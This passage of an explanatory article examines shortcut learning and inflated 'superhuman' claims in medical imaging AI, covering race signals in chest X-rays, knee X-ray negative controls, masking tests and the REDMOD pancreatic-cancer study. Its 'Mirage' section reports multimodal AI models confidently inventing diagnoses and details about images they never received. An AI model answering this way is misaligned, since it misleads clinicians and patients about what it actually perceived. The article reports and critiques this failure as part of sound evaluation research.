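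The removal tests have a different weakness. Because the researchers trained a new network for each kind of altered picture, a high score shows that enough information was left, but not that the original network had ignored what they removed. Suppose bone shape, body fat and exposure were each enough to predict race. Removing any one of them would hardly change the score, and a researcher who tested them in turn would wrongly rule out all three. Something like this happened with the filtered pictures. Several separate bands each contained most of the information about race, and the networks could still predict it when any one band was removed.

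Weak clues can also combine in numbers that no list would cover. If clues are independent and follow bell-shaped distributions, it takes about 220 of them, each as weak as body-mass index, to reach an AUC of 0.97. A chest X-ray could well contain that many, and the combined test covered only the handful of factors that hospitals write down. Gichoya and colleagues accept that a combination of features may be partly responsible. (Other researchers have taken a different approach and trained networks on deliberately implausible labels, such as beer drinking from knee X-rays.)

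The tests show that the signal is real, that it is spread over most of the picture, and that much of it is redundant.

### Partial explanations since 2022

Burns and colleagues looked for the signal in overall brightness. They discarded the structure of each X-ray and kept only a count of how many pixels had each shade of grey. From these counts alone, the best program separated Black patients from all others with an AUC of 0.77 in a pool of almost 300,000 images.

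That figure is probably too high as a measure of what brightness reveals about race. The same type of program scored 0.60 on the Boston images alone and 0.66 on those from the other three medical centres, and reached 0.77 only when the researchers pooled them. About 18% of the Boston images came from Black patients, compared with about 40% of the others, so a program that could recognise the hospital from its shades of grey would have had an advantage in guessing race. The best result within a single centre was 0.75, on Emory images that one model of scanner had taken at one voltage. Brightness does help predict race, but its scores are well below the 0.99 for whole images.

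The shades of grey in an X-ray depend partly on how staff take and process the picture. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, summarise a 2024 article on this by Lotter in *Nature Communications* as showing that technical settings contribute a great deal to the recognition of race. They single out the view, meaning whether the beam enters through the patient's back or chest. It usually enters through the chest when a patient is too ill to stand, so the view also carries information about health.

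They don't quantify how much of the effect these settings explain, but the test by Burns and colleagues suggests that the share is limited. With the scanner model, voltage and exposure nearly constant, the network still scored 0.99. The scanner was a mobile bedside unit, so the view probably varied little too. A network may well use these settings when they differ between groups, but it can identify race without them.

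In *Not So Black and White*, Bachina, Garin and colleagues (2023) make the stronger claim that networks may recognise race mainly through confounders such as sex and age. They trained a network on the Stanford images to separate White from non-White patients and tested it on Boston images, varying the proportion of men and women in each group. The AUC was about 0.93 at one extreme and 0.87 at the other, where every White patient was a woman and every non-White patient was a man. When they varied age in the same way, the AUC fell to 0.85.

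By these numbers, sex and age account for roughly a fifth of the effect at most, which doesn't support "mainly". A network that identified race only through sex would have been completely wrong at one end of the scale and completely right at the other. The actual network lost 0.06 of its 0.43 advantage over chance, and 0.08 in the test with age.

Sutariya and Petersen tried to remove the race signal before training. They trained networks on the Boston images to diagnose disease, not race, and then measured how well race could be predicted from the trained networks. On Stanford images the AUC was 0.62. Cropping every X-ray to a rectangle around the lungs reduced it to 0.59, and blanking out everything outside the lungs and a margin around them reduced it to 0.57. Relative to chance, which is an AUC of 0.5, cropping removed about a quarter of the readable signal and blanking removed nearly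 half. A third method, which evens out local contrast, had no effect.

None of the methods made much difference on the Boston images, where the AUC stayed between 0.63 and 0.64. The information was evidently still there, but the methods changed how well a read-out built in Boston worked at Stanford. The starting point of 0.62 is far below the scores of networks trained to recognise race, so the experiment provides little evidence of how those networks do it.

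### Were radiologists tested?

Gichoya and colleagues did not test whether radiologists could tell a patient's race from an X-ray. They describe a "widely held, but tacit, belief" among radiologists that the task is almost impossible. MIT News reported this belief as fact, calling the task a feat that "even the most seasoned physicians cannot do". Burns and colleagues wrote more carefully that radiologists are not trained for the task and have not been proven capable of it.

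Yang, Liu and colleagues later tested three radiologists on 480 X-rays from the Boston collection, with equal numbers from each group, in *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2024). For each X-ray, the radiologists chose a sex, an age bracket and a race (Asian, Black, White or other). They did fairly well on sex, much worse on age, and only slightly better than guessing on race. Yang and colleagues also extracted the same information from CheXzero, a network trained on X-rays and their accompanying reports without racial labels. Its AUC was 0.92 for identifying women and 0.78 for identifying Black patients.

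This was a forced-choice test, but it included only three radiologists, all from one university. They had no practice or feedback, whereas the researchers had fitted the read-out from CheXzero to examples labelled by race. Giving one answer per picture instead of a graded rating also tends to lower a person's AUC. The ophthalmologists in Delavari and colleagues' experiment also performed close to chance until they had a fifteen-minute lesson. Radiologists can't be given a similar lesson on race in X-rays because no one has found the features to teach. The networks outperform radiologists who have had no training in the task, but no one knows whether radiologists could learn it.

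### Information a model contains and information it uses

Hospitals have little reason to predict race from an X-ray, since they can ask the patient. But a network trained to find disease might also learn to detect race, which could then affect its diagnoses. Banerjee and colleagues point out that if such a network misdiagnosed Black patients for this reason, radiologists looking at the same images couldn't tell. As evidence that this could happen, they took a network trained to find disease, froze it, and trained only a new final layer to predict race. The AUC for Black patients was 0.86.

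*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) shows why this is weak evidence. A diagnostic network turns an image into a long list of numbers, which its final layer weights and adds to produce a diagnosis. Suppose the list has only two numbers, *a* and *b*, which vary independently and by the same amount. If *a* + *b* indicates disease and *a* − *b* indicates race, a new final layer can recover race perfectly. But the sum and the difference are uncorrelated, so the diagnosis doesn't depend on race.

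Glocker and colleagues then applied the read-out test to networks that could not have learned anything about race from X-rays. On Stanford images, a network trained only on everyday photographs gave an AUC of 0.78 for Black patients, the same as a network trained to find disease. An untrained network with random settings still gave 0.67. Much of what the test detects is therefore information in the X-ray that survives almost any processing. If race can't be read out of a network, the network isn't using it, but a successful read-out doesn't show that it is.

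To better test whether the network used race in its diagnoses, they combined three other checks. The first redrew the test set so that racial groups matched in age and disease rates. Before matching, the network wrongly cleared 25% of Black patients with a recorded finding in the Boston images, compared with 19% of White patients. After matching, the figures were 21% and 20%, so most of the gap had come from differences in age and disease rates. But in the Stanford images, even after matching, the network detected fluid around the lungs in 72% of Black patients who had it, compared with 78% of White patients.

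For the second check, Glocker and colleagues trained a network to predict disease, sex and race together. This did not make its diagnoses more accurate, which suggests that race added nothing useful. For the third, they found the directions along which the network's internal numbers varied most, and checked whether the direction that separated sick from healthy patients also separated racial groups. It mostly did not, although the final scores for fluid around the lungs differed between Black patients and others. They report no strong evidence that the network used race, but say their methods could miss a weak effect.

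MIT News (2024) reports a study in which the networks that predicted demographic traits best also had the largest gaps in diagnostic accuracy between groups. The researchers suggest that these networks may be using demographic traits as shortcuts when making diagnoses. But this is a correlation across networks, and some other difference between them could explain both results.

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) reports on 299 diagnostic models that ranked sick patients above healthy ones about equally well in every racial group, with no significant difference in AUC. But when every group had the same cut-off for a positive result, many models gave more false alarms in one group than in another. This can happen because raising all the scores in one group leaves their order unchanged but pushes more healthy patients over the cut-off. The gap was about as large in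 models built on an untrained network with random settings (0.093 on average) as in those built on trained ones, so a gap in false alarms does not show that training taught a network to recognise race. This does not rule out that the models use race, since Glocker and colleagues could also detect race from random networks.

A direct test would change the racial signal in an X-ray, leave the disease alone, and see whether the diagnosis changed, much as Funke and colleagues changed the colour of lines. That requires knowing what the signal is. The cropping by Sutariya and Petersen is a less precise substitute. On the Stanford images, it made race harder to detect but barely lowered diagnostic AUC, from 0.742 to 0.738, so diagnosis depended little on what the cropping removed. The average gap in diagnostic AUC between racial groups narrowed only from 0.078 to 0.068, and on the Boston images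 it widened slightly.

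## Predicting beer drinking from knee X-rays, and answering questions about missing images

In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained small image networks to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoided beer and which avoided refried beans. The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, though nothing in a knee X-ray should reveal what a patient eats or drinks. To show how easily a false claim arises, the researchers had chosen labels that make no medical sense. If the label had been future knee pain, an AUC of 0.73 could have been mistaken for a discovery.

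### How the image predicts the diet

The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American research project that collected them at several clinics. ZME Science reports that the collection had more than 25,000 X-rays and that networks could identify the clinic with 98.2% accuracy. Images differ between clinics in ways such as the look produced by the make of machine, the position of the labels, and the areas that staff black out to hide patients' details. Clinics also serve different populations, who eat and drink differently. A network that recognises the clinic can therefore predict diet better than chance, even if the knee contains no information about diet.

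Suppose two clinics have 100 patients each, and 60 patients avoid beer at the first but only 30 at the second. A network that detects only the clinic gives everyone at the first the same higher score and everyone at the second the same lower score. In a random pair of one avoider and one drinker, the avoider has the higher score 42% of the time and the two tie 45% of the time. Counting ties as half, the AUC is 0.65, slightly more than the real networks scored for beans.

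The network probably needed more than one clue to predict beer drinking. ZME Science reports accuracies of 98.7% for sex and 92.1% for race from the same X-rays (though it also calls the AUCs for beer and beans "accuracy", so these figures may be AUCs too). Men and women differ in how much they drink, so recognising a man's knee helps a network predict beer drinking. Unlike the clinic's labels, sex does show in the bones. A prediction can therefore be based on real anatomy without being evidence of a link between knees and beer.

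### Why the usual safeguards failed

The researchers made saliency maps of the predictions about beans. InDepthNH's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don't* shows one from each clinic, and the highlighted areas vary from X-ray to X-ray. Such maps tend to look meaningful because they always highlight something, and almost everything in a knee X-ray is anatomy, so a doctor can supply a reason why the highlighted part of the joint might matter. If the real clue is a slight difference in brightness across the whole picture, a map can't mark it because it has no specific location.

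Some saliency maps hardly depend on the network. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which the maps stayed nearly the same after researchers replaced the network's settings with random ones, which suggests that the maps were mostly tracing edges in the picture. Physics World describes an audit of networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Some of the maps marked medically relevant areas, but the networks did worse on new data, and the auditors traced this to shortcuts.

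Hill and colleagues also tried to remove the clues. According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don't*, this was "only marginally successful", because a network that could no longer use one clue learned another that it had previously ignored. Standardising images removes only the differences that someone has thought of, and a network can use the others instead, as happened when researchers tried to eliminate explanations for the race signal in chest X-rays. Standardising also cannot remove the differences between men's and women's knees.

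The networks could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. But the researchers warn that this shows what a network can detect, not what it used to predict beer drinking, according to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*.

Comparing similar patients with each other works better than cleaning the images, provided the researcher knows which factors to hold constant. In the two-clinic example, the AUC within each clinic is exactly 0.5 because all patients at the same clinic get the same score. Splitting the patients by sex as well would remove the other obvious clue.

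### Choosing a negative control and reading its result

An overseer can use the beer experiment as a negative control. Suppose a company reports that its network predicts future knee pain from these X-rays with an AUC of 0.75. The overseer can ask the company to train the same network in the same way on the same X-rays to predict beer drinking. If the AUC for beer drinking is 0.73, then 0.75 for knee pain is little evidence that the network found a sign of future pain in the knee, since a network can score nearly as high on this collection by using shortcuts.

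A good control label must be open to the same shortcuts as the real label, so it should vary between clinics, machines, years and kinds of patient about as much as the real one does. Patients' answers to a questionnaire about food often vary this way. Shuffled labels, like those in Delavari and colleagues' retina study, can expose mistakes such as test photographs ending up in the training set, but they can't reveal these shortcuts because shuffling breaks every link between the label and the clinic. On the knee X-rays, a network trained on shuffled beer labels should score about 0.5, however many shortcuts the images contain.

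The overseer should choose the control before seeing any results, so that nobody can pick one that happens to give the desired answer. The number of patients and the share of positive cases should be similar to those for the real label. It also helps to use several controls, because any one of them may happen not to vary between the clinics. (Researchers who predicted sudden cardiac death from heart recordings built a control into their study.)

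A high score on the control removes the reason for believing the claim but doesn't refute it, because knee pain could leave real signs in an X-ray that also contains shortcuts. The overseer also can't find the real effect by subtracting 0.73 from 0.75, since the two labels won't depend on the clinic to the same degree. The company has to produce better evidence, for example by testing the network within single clinics or at clinics that supplied no training data.

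A score near 0.5 is reassuring only if the network could have used shortcuts to predict the control label. The overseer can check this without any images by measuring how well the clinic, age and sex predict that label. If they can't predict it at all, the network's failure to predict it is little evidence about the real claim.

### Hiding the part of the image that matters

Another easy test is to black out the part of the image that doctors need for a diagnosis and measure performance again. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, did this with 93,203 chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital, labelled for five conditions. They hid the lungs either along their outline or behind a rectangle. The rectangle also hides the shape of the lungs and much of what lies between them. Networks trained and tested on X-rays with the rectangle still reached AUCs of 0.74 for pneumonia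 and at least 0.85 for fluid around the lungs. A simple program that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the beam scored 0.60 and 0.72, so these three facts don't fully explain the networks' performance.

Networks trained on whole X-rays did better on images without the lungs than on images of the lungs alone. For three of the five conditions, their scores on the lungs alone were close to chance or below it.

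Some of this has legitimate explanations. Fluid around the lungs can show outside the outline, and the heart stays partly visible when only the lungs are hidden. A network that was not trained on pictures of cut-out lungs on a black background may also fail simply because they differ from its training images. To test how much disease a person could still see, Sourget and colleagues asked a radiology resident with five years of experience to read 75 pictures, some whole and some masked. The pictures without lungs included 35 cases of the five conditions, and he found 2 of them, one of which was an enlarged heart.

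A single reader is a weak human baseline, and he had trouble with some of the whole X-rays too, because he did not know the direction of the beam. But the gap is large, and it is the kind people call superhuman perception. The networks were detecting something he could not, and much of it was probably not the disease. For enlarged hearts, covering parts of the image, as Dieck and colleagues had done with retinas, showed that a network was relying partly on pacemakers, which are common in patients with enlarged hearts but don't cause the enlargement.

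Sourget and colleagues expected the networks trained on X-rays without the lungs to do badly on another hospital's X-rays, and these networks had AUCs of only 0.51 to 0.63 there. But the AUCs of the networks trained on whole X-rays also fell, to between 0.56 and 0.72, so the external test separated the two groups less clearly than the researchers had hoped.

They then applied the masking test to glaucoma, an eye disease that damages the optic nerve. Doctors suspect glaucoma when the cup, a hollow in the middle of the optic disc, takes up too much of the disc. The 1,345 photographs of the retina came from three kinds of camera. With the disc hidden, the AUC was 0.58 when the mask followed the disc's outline and 0.44 when it was a rectangle, compared with 0.68 for whole photographs and 0.78 for the disc alone. The networks appeared to rely on the disc, as doctors do, so the test gave no sign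 of a shortcut.

In a further test, Sourget and colleagues enlarged the mask in one group of photographs, either the healthy eyes or the eyes with glaucoma, and left the other group alone. Disc size is not by itself a sign of glaucoma, but the AUC of the network that saw only discs rose to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement. The network was apparently responding to disc size instead of the proportions of the cup, although the larger cut-out also exposes a thin ring of retina, which may have contributed. Disc size varies between populations, so such a network could do worse for groups that were rare in its training data.

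Masking shows which parts of an image a network uses, but not which properties of those parts, so it can't expose a shortcut inside the region doctors look at.

### Taking the image away altogether

Many current AI models accept both pictures and text, so a tester can leave out the picture and still ask the question. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them without images to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. These included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. On average, the models answered more than 60% of the questions without expressing doubt or mentioning that the image was missing, which the researchers call a mirage. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence,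 most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time.

The models gave detailed answers about the missing images. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. The team also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image. Each request falsely stated that it had one attachment, as might happen when an upload fails. The answers leaned towards disease, and heart attacks and melanoma were among the most common.

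The rate depends heavily on how people ask. When the researchers used the ordinary chat interfaces, the same models more often admitted that an image was missing, unless the message mentioned an attachment. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* reports a separate test in which models made up a diagnosis based on the patient's stated age, gender and race only 18% of the time.

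Answers without images were often correct, which matters more for claims about perception. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six widely used tests of visual understanding, with and without the images. The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average when the images were missing.

That figure makes the problem look worse than it is, because it includes lucky guesses. On a test of yes-or-no questions, a model that scored 70% with images and guessed at random without them would keep about 71% of its accuracy. MicroVQA, a test about microscope images, has five options per question, so random guessing scores about 20%. GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and about 44% without them, so it kept 71% of its accuracy but only 57% of its lead over guessing. *Mirage* also states that, for every model and test, accuracy without images was higher than the amount the images added. Its own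 counts for Gemini 3 Pro contradict this on two tests. On MicroVQA, that model scored 32% without images and 69% with them, so the images added 37 points.

Even so, more than half of a model's lead over guessing can come from the text of the questions. Asadi and colleagues took a small language model that cannot process images and trained it on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays from a test called ReXVQA, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same test, it beat every large model in the comparison and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that it reads X-rays better than doctors. The questions and answer options evidently contain patterns that a model can use to predict the answers.

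A missing-image test is therefore a good control for any claim of this kind, but the tester should not tell the model that the image is missing. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that they had removed the image and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three tests they tried. Developers often use that instruction to find and remove questions that need no image, so they probably miss some. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model works differently when it treats the image as present, though they accept that this is an inference from its answers.

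The researchers also propose repairing existing tests with a method called B-Clean, which deletes every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. On three tests this left only 23% to 26% of the questions. Lucky guesses account for a good part of the deletions. If three models guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right on about 49% of the questions, and B-Clean would delete all of those. Many of the remaining questions have wording that points to a wrong answer. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned version of MicroVQA with the images supplied, which is worse than guessing. The researchers say the cleaned scores are suitable only for comparing the models used in the cleaning, but the scores may not be reliable even for that.

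A follow-up study, *Mirage Probes* (2026), examined two open models and found that their internal activity, with the image present, indicated which answers were of the mirage kind. It distinguishes models that behave as though they had an image from models that answer from the wording, because the two may need different remedies. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) trained ten base models to refuse when the image did not support an answer. Mirage rates fell from 45–88% to 3–18%, but the models also refused some questions when the image was fine. Mirages disappeared for blank images, and those that remained came from images of the right kind but the wrong patient or scene. A tester who tries only a blank image could therefore pass a model that still answers when given the wrong scan.

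### Tools that search for shortcuts

Someone has to design each of these tests for the case at hand, but two tools from 2026 automate part of the work for medical images.

RoentMod, by Cooke and colleagues, edits a real chest X-ray to add a disease the user names, while keeping the rest of the patient's anatomy. A radiologist and a radiology resident judged 93% of 800 edited X-rays realistic. For six of the eight diseases tried, the requested disease appeared in 89% to 99% of the edited X-rays. The researchers dropped the other two diseases and used the tool to test four existing diagnostic models. They added one disease to X-rays with no recorded disease and checked whether the models' scores for other diseases changed.

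The scores changed in all four models. Even in Ark+, the model least prone to this, adding a lung mass raised the scores for unrelated diseases by 20 to 58 percentile points. The models seem to base their score for each disease partly on general signs of illness. When Cooke and colleagues trained a model on both real and edited X-rays, most of these effects disappeared and its AUC rose by 3% to 19% on held-out X-rays from the same collection.

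The edits are less precise than the test requires. The readers found an enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of the pictures edited to show something else, and in 92% of those edited to add fluid in the lungs. A model that raises its score for an enlarged heart in such a picture may be right. Cooke and colleagues also acknowledge that the editing may leave traces that people can't see but a network could react to. Retraining also made the model tend to underrate a second disease when one was already present, because every edited X-ray contained exactly one added disease.

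In *SHORTKIT-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) present software that checks for shortcuts without needing new images. A network converts each image into a list of numbers, and the software applies more than 20 methods to test whether that list reveals a trait such as sex or race. They recommend looking for agreement between methods, because single methods are unreliable. Three of the 13 they benchmarked reported a shortcut every time on artificial data that contained none.

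Without those three methods, the evidence from real X-rays is modest. Three to five of the remaining ten methods detected sex in images from Stanford, and three or four detected race. Only two detected race in images from Boston. One of those two was probably a method that also raised false alarms every time on artificial lists of 512 numbers, and at least one of the medical networks produces lists of 768.

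The simplest method, a read-out much like the one Banerjee and colleagues used, detected sex but not race. Cajas and colleagues think the networks store race in a less direct form. But Banerjee and colleagues' read-out did detect race, so the failure may be due more to the small samples of 1,500 to 2,000 images, or to where the software sets its threshold. An overseer who relied on this method alone would have concluded that the networks held no signal for race, although other researchers had already found one.

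Even a correct alarm shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it for diagnosis, as Glocker and colleagues had shown for race. The software can also check only traits that someone has recorded for each patient, just as RoentMod can add only a disease that the user names. With the knee X-rays, it could have tested for the clinic or the patient's sex, but not for an unrecorded quirk of the equipment. Training a network to predict beer drinking can reveal that such a quirk exists, even if nobody has identified it.

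## Finding pancreatic cancer in scans that doctors read as normal

The pancreas is a gland behind the stomach that makes insulin and digestive juices. Its most common cancer, pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma, rarely causes symptoms until it has spread. Doctors look for it with computed tomography (CT), which combines X-ray measurements from many angles into cross-sectional images of the body. However, a tumour large enough to show on a scan is often too advanced to cure.

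Some patients with pancreatic cancer had a CT scan for another reason in the years before their diagnosis, and a radiologist reported it as normal. Researchers can label these scans "later had cancer", and that label doesn't depend on what anyone saw in the scan. If they used the radiologists' readings as labels instead, every disagreement would count as the model's mistake, and no model could outscore the radiologists. Brennan and colleagues' mammograms from women who later developed breast cancer had the same kind of label, and death records can provide similar labels for heart recordings.

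A team led from the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota applied this design to the pancreas. *Next-generation AI for visually occult pancreatic cancer detection in a low-prevalence setting* (Mukherjee, Antony and colleagues, 2026) presents their program, REDMOD. The senior author, Ajit Goenka, says in GI & Hepatology News' *AI model flags pancreatic cancer on CT more than a year before diagnosis* that the relevant information is "below the threshold of human visual perception".

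### What REDMOD measures

The researchers collected scans from 219 patients who later developed pancreatic cancer. According to BMJ Group's *Offers potential to shift diagnosis to early stage, treatable disease, say researchers*, 87 of the scans were taken 3 to 12 months before diagnosis, 76 were taken 12 to 24 months before, and 56 were taken more than 24 months before, up to about three years. The controls were 1,243 people who stayed free of the disease for at least three years, matched to the patients by age, sex and date of scan. The team trained REDMOD on 969 of the scans and tested it on the other 493.

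The ASCO Post's *AI Model Enables Earlier Detection of Pancreatic Cancer on Routine CT Scans* describes a program that uses a network to outline the pancreas, then calculates 968 numbers that describe the tissue inside the outline. Many of these numbers measure texture. As an invented example, a row of pixels with brightness 1, 1, 2, 2 has the same average and the same amount of each shade as a row with 1, 2, 1, 2, but two of the three pairs of neighbouring pixels match in the first row and none match in the second.

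Next, the program keeps the 40 numbers that are most informative about the label and overlap least with one another. Two statistical methods turn these into a risk score. One is logistic regression, which Yamashita and colleagues also used on the retina, and the other adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. Nine tenths of the 40 numbers come from copies of the scan that a filter had separated into coarser and finer detail. Without filtering, the AUC was 0.74 instead of 0.82.

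Each of the 40 numbers has a known formula, unlike the features inside an image network. But a doctor can't tell from the formula what has changed in the tissue, and nobody can calculate the number by eye.

### The scores and the lead time

Flora reports in *REDMOD Flagged Pancreatic Cancer an Average of 16 Months Before Diagnosis* that REDMOD flagged 46 of the 63 future patients in the test set and 81 of the 430 controls. This gives it a sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom a test flags) of 73.0% and a specificity (the share of people without the disease whom a test clears) of 81.1%.

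The published 95% confidence interval for the AUC of 0.82 is 0.81 to 0.83, which looks much too narrow for a test with 63 patients. A standard formula gives about 0.75 to 0.89. Even 0.75 is far above chance, so the scans almost certainly contain some signal.

Press accounts emphasise that REDMOD detected the cancers 475 days before diagnosis on average (the figure is a median). This lead time mostly reflects which scans the researchers collected, rather than the program's skill. Judging by the dates of the 219 scans, the median scan was taken about 15 or 16 months before diagnosis, so a program that flagged scans at random would have had nearly the same lead time. REDMOD's sensitivity at different times before diagnosis is more informative. It was 75% for scans from the last year, 75% for the year before that, and 68% for older ones.

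### The comparison with radiologists

Two radiologists who specialised in the abdomen read the same test scans without knowing who had later developed cancer. *Can a Radiomic AI Model Facilitate Earlier CT Detection of Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma?* (Hall, 2026) gives their experience as three years after residency. BMJ Group calls them "experienced", but two people at that stage are a small sample for judging what experts can perceive. Their pooled sensitivity was 38.9%, or 49 correct alarms in 126 readings of cancer patients' scans.

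For scans taken more than two years before diagnosis, the radiologists' sensitivity fell to 23%, compared with REDMOD's 68%. If the test set had the same mix of scan dates as the whole collection, this group had only about 16 patients, so each patient changes REDMOD's sensitivity by about 6 percentage points.

The comparison of 73% with 39% also leaves out false alarms. The radiologists' specificity was 92.2%, according to Live Science's *New AI model spots pancreatic cancer up to 3 years earlier*, so they wrongly flagged about 8 of every 100 healthy people. REDMOD wrongly flagged 19. Flagging more scans can raise sensitivity by itself. If the radiologists had flagged extra scans at random until they matched REDMOD's false alarm rate, they would have caught 46% of the cancers.

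The radiologists could probably have caught more cancers by also flagging the scans they had hesitated over. Psychologists often assume that the strength of such suspicions follows bell-shaped curves, equally wide for healthy and sick people. On that assumption, the radiologists would have caught about 60% of the cancers. They would have trailed the AI by 13 percentage points instead of 34, and with 63 patients, a 13-point gap is hard to distinguish from luck.

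Graded ratings avoid this problem, and the group used them in an earlier study. AuntMinnie's *CT radiomics, AI can yield early detection of pancreatic cancer* reports that two radiologists rated each pancreas on a five-point scale and reached AUCs of 0.70 and 0.62. The group's earlier model scored 0.98 on the same test. REDMOD's 0.82 is higher than either radiologist's score, though it comes from different scans. The smaller share of cancer patients in the REDMOD test can't by itself explain the fall from 0.98 to 0.82, because AUC doesn't depend on how common a disease is. The earlier model may have benefited from a difference between its patients and controls that had nothing to do with cancer.

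The choice of scans also put radiologists at a disadvantage. Every scan from a person later diagnosed with pancreatic cancer was in the study because a radiologist had read it as normal. If a radiologist had noticed something, the patient would probably have been diagnosed then, and the scan would not have qualified. This is a sensible way to test whether any signal remains in scans that doctors have cleared, but it exaggerates how far a model would outperform radiologists on all the scans they see.

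The result also weakens the claim that people can't see the signal. On scans that earlier radiologists had read as normal, the two readers flagged 39% of the future patients and 8% of the controls. The researchers define "visually occult" cancer as disease with no discernible mass even when experts look again. The readers' result fits that definition, because a radiologist might notice a slightly shrunken gland or a widened duct without seeing a mass.

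Readers' results also depend on what they know about the task. A radiologist who expects one scan in eight to come from a future cancer patient will examine the pancreas more closely than one who is looking for kidney stones. Practice with feedback might also help, since radiologists seldom find out what happened to patients whose scans they cleared.

### Early cancer or something associated with it?

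A later diagnosis shows that a patient developed cancer, but not that the cancer was present on the day of the scan. BMJ Group calls the disease "stage 0" in its release, but that is an inference from a diagnosis made months or years later. REDMOD could be detecting the first effects of a tumour, a long-standing condition that makes cancer more likely, or a difference between the two groups of scans that has no medical meaning.

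A growing tumour should become easier to detect as diagnosis approaches. REDMOD's sensitivity rose only from 68% to 75%, which would also fit a program that detects a lasting trait of the patient, though the groups are too small to tell. In patients with repeat scans some months apart, the program gave the same answer 90% to 92% of the time. BMJ Group presents this as a sign of reliability, but a program responding to chronic illness or body build would be just as consistent.

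Age is one possible confounder. Despite the matching, the future patients were 69 years old on average and the controls 64. If ages within each group have a standard deviation of ten years, age alone would separate the groups with an AUC of about 0.64. The pancreas tends to shrink and gain fat as people get older, so measurements of its texture could easily reflect age.

REDMOD could also have used the scanner or hospital as a shortcut, as with the knee X-rays. BMJ Group doesn't list either among the matching factors, and texture measurements are sensitive to scanner settings. Two external tests count against this explanation. REDMOD correctly cleared 81.3% of 539 people from several hospitals and 87.5% of 80 people in a public collection. If it had learned to flag scans from unfamiliar hospitals, it should have raised many more false alarms in these tests.

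Both figures, however, are specificities, so they measure how often REDMOD clears healthy people elsewhere. They don't measure how often it finds cancer, and a program that cleared everyone would score 100%. The researchers measured the 73% sensitivity on a test set split off from the same collection as the training scans.

An overseer could ask the researchers to run a negative control by training the same kind of program on the spleen instead of the pancreas, using the same scans. Images of the spleen would also reflect the patient's age, hospital and scanner, but they should contain much less information about an early tumour in the pancreas. If the spleen program predicted the cancer equally well, that would cast serious doubt on the claim.

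A signal that was strongest where the tumour later appeared would be even better evidence, because age, body build or a scanner setting could hardly produce that pattern. The training scans had no visible tumour to mark, so the researchers designed REDMOD to score the pancreas as a whole. They are now investigating whether the signal follows this pattern, according to Mayo Clinic's *AI identifies pancreatic cancer years before diagnosis, offering potential for earlier treatment* (2026).

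### What an alarm is worth

Even a real signal may be of little use if the disease is rare. In an invented example, 1% of 100,000 people have the disease, and a test has 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The test flags 700 of the 1,000 sick people and 9,900 of the 99,000 healthy ones. Only 700 of the 10,600 people flagged, or 6.6%, have the disease.

The table applies the same calculation to REDMOD and the two radiologists, using their measured sensitivities and specificities but the same invented 1%.

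| | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented test | 70% | 90% | 700 | 9,900 | 6.6% |
| REDMOD | 73.0% | 81.1% | 730 | 18,711 | 3.8% |
| Two radiologists | 38.9% | 92.2% | 389 | 7,722 | 4.8% |

REDMOD would find 341 more cancers than the radiologists and raise about 11,000 more false alarms, or 32 for each additional cancer. In the actual test set, where 12.8% of people had cancer, 36% of its alarms were correct. Because this percentage depends on how common the disease is, the review *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer* says researchers must report a test's performance at the disease rate in the population where they intend to use it. The review cites an analysis of programs that predict pancreatic cancer from health records, which found that consistently fewer than 1% of their alarms would be correct in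 the general population.

When a disease is rare, specificity matters more than the sensitivity that headlines report. Raising the invented test's sensitivity from 70% to 90% would increase the share of alarms that are correct only from 6.6% to 8.3%. Raising its specificity from 90% to 99% instead would increase that share to 41%.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what doctors do next. After a suspicious mammogram, doctors have established ways to follow up. Goenka acknowledges that no such procedure exists yet for a pancreas that looks normal but has a high REDMOD score. He suggests closer surveillance, molecular imaging, or an ultrasound probe passed down the throat to take tissue samples, though it is hard to know where to sample when there is no visible mass. The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force already advises against screening for pancreatic cancer in people without symptoms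 or known high risk, partly because of the harm from false alarms, as *Artificial intelligence detection of pancreatic cancer* notes. Goenka therefore wants to start with high-risk patients, such as some people with newly diagnosed diabetes.

### What a randomised trial adds

These calculations can't show whether patients would be better off. To find out, researchers need to compare people whose doctors use the program with similar people whose doctors don't. The Swedish MASAI trial made such a comparison for breast cancer screening, and Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

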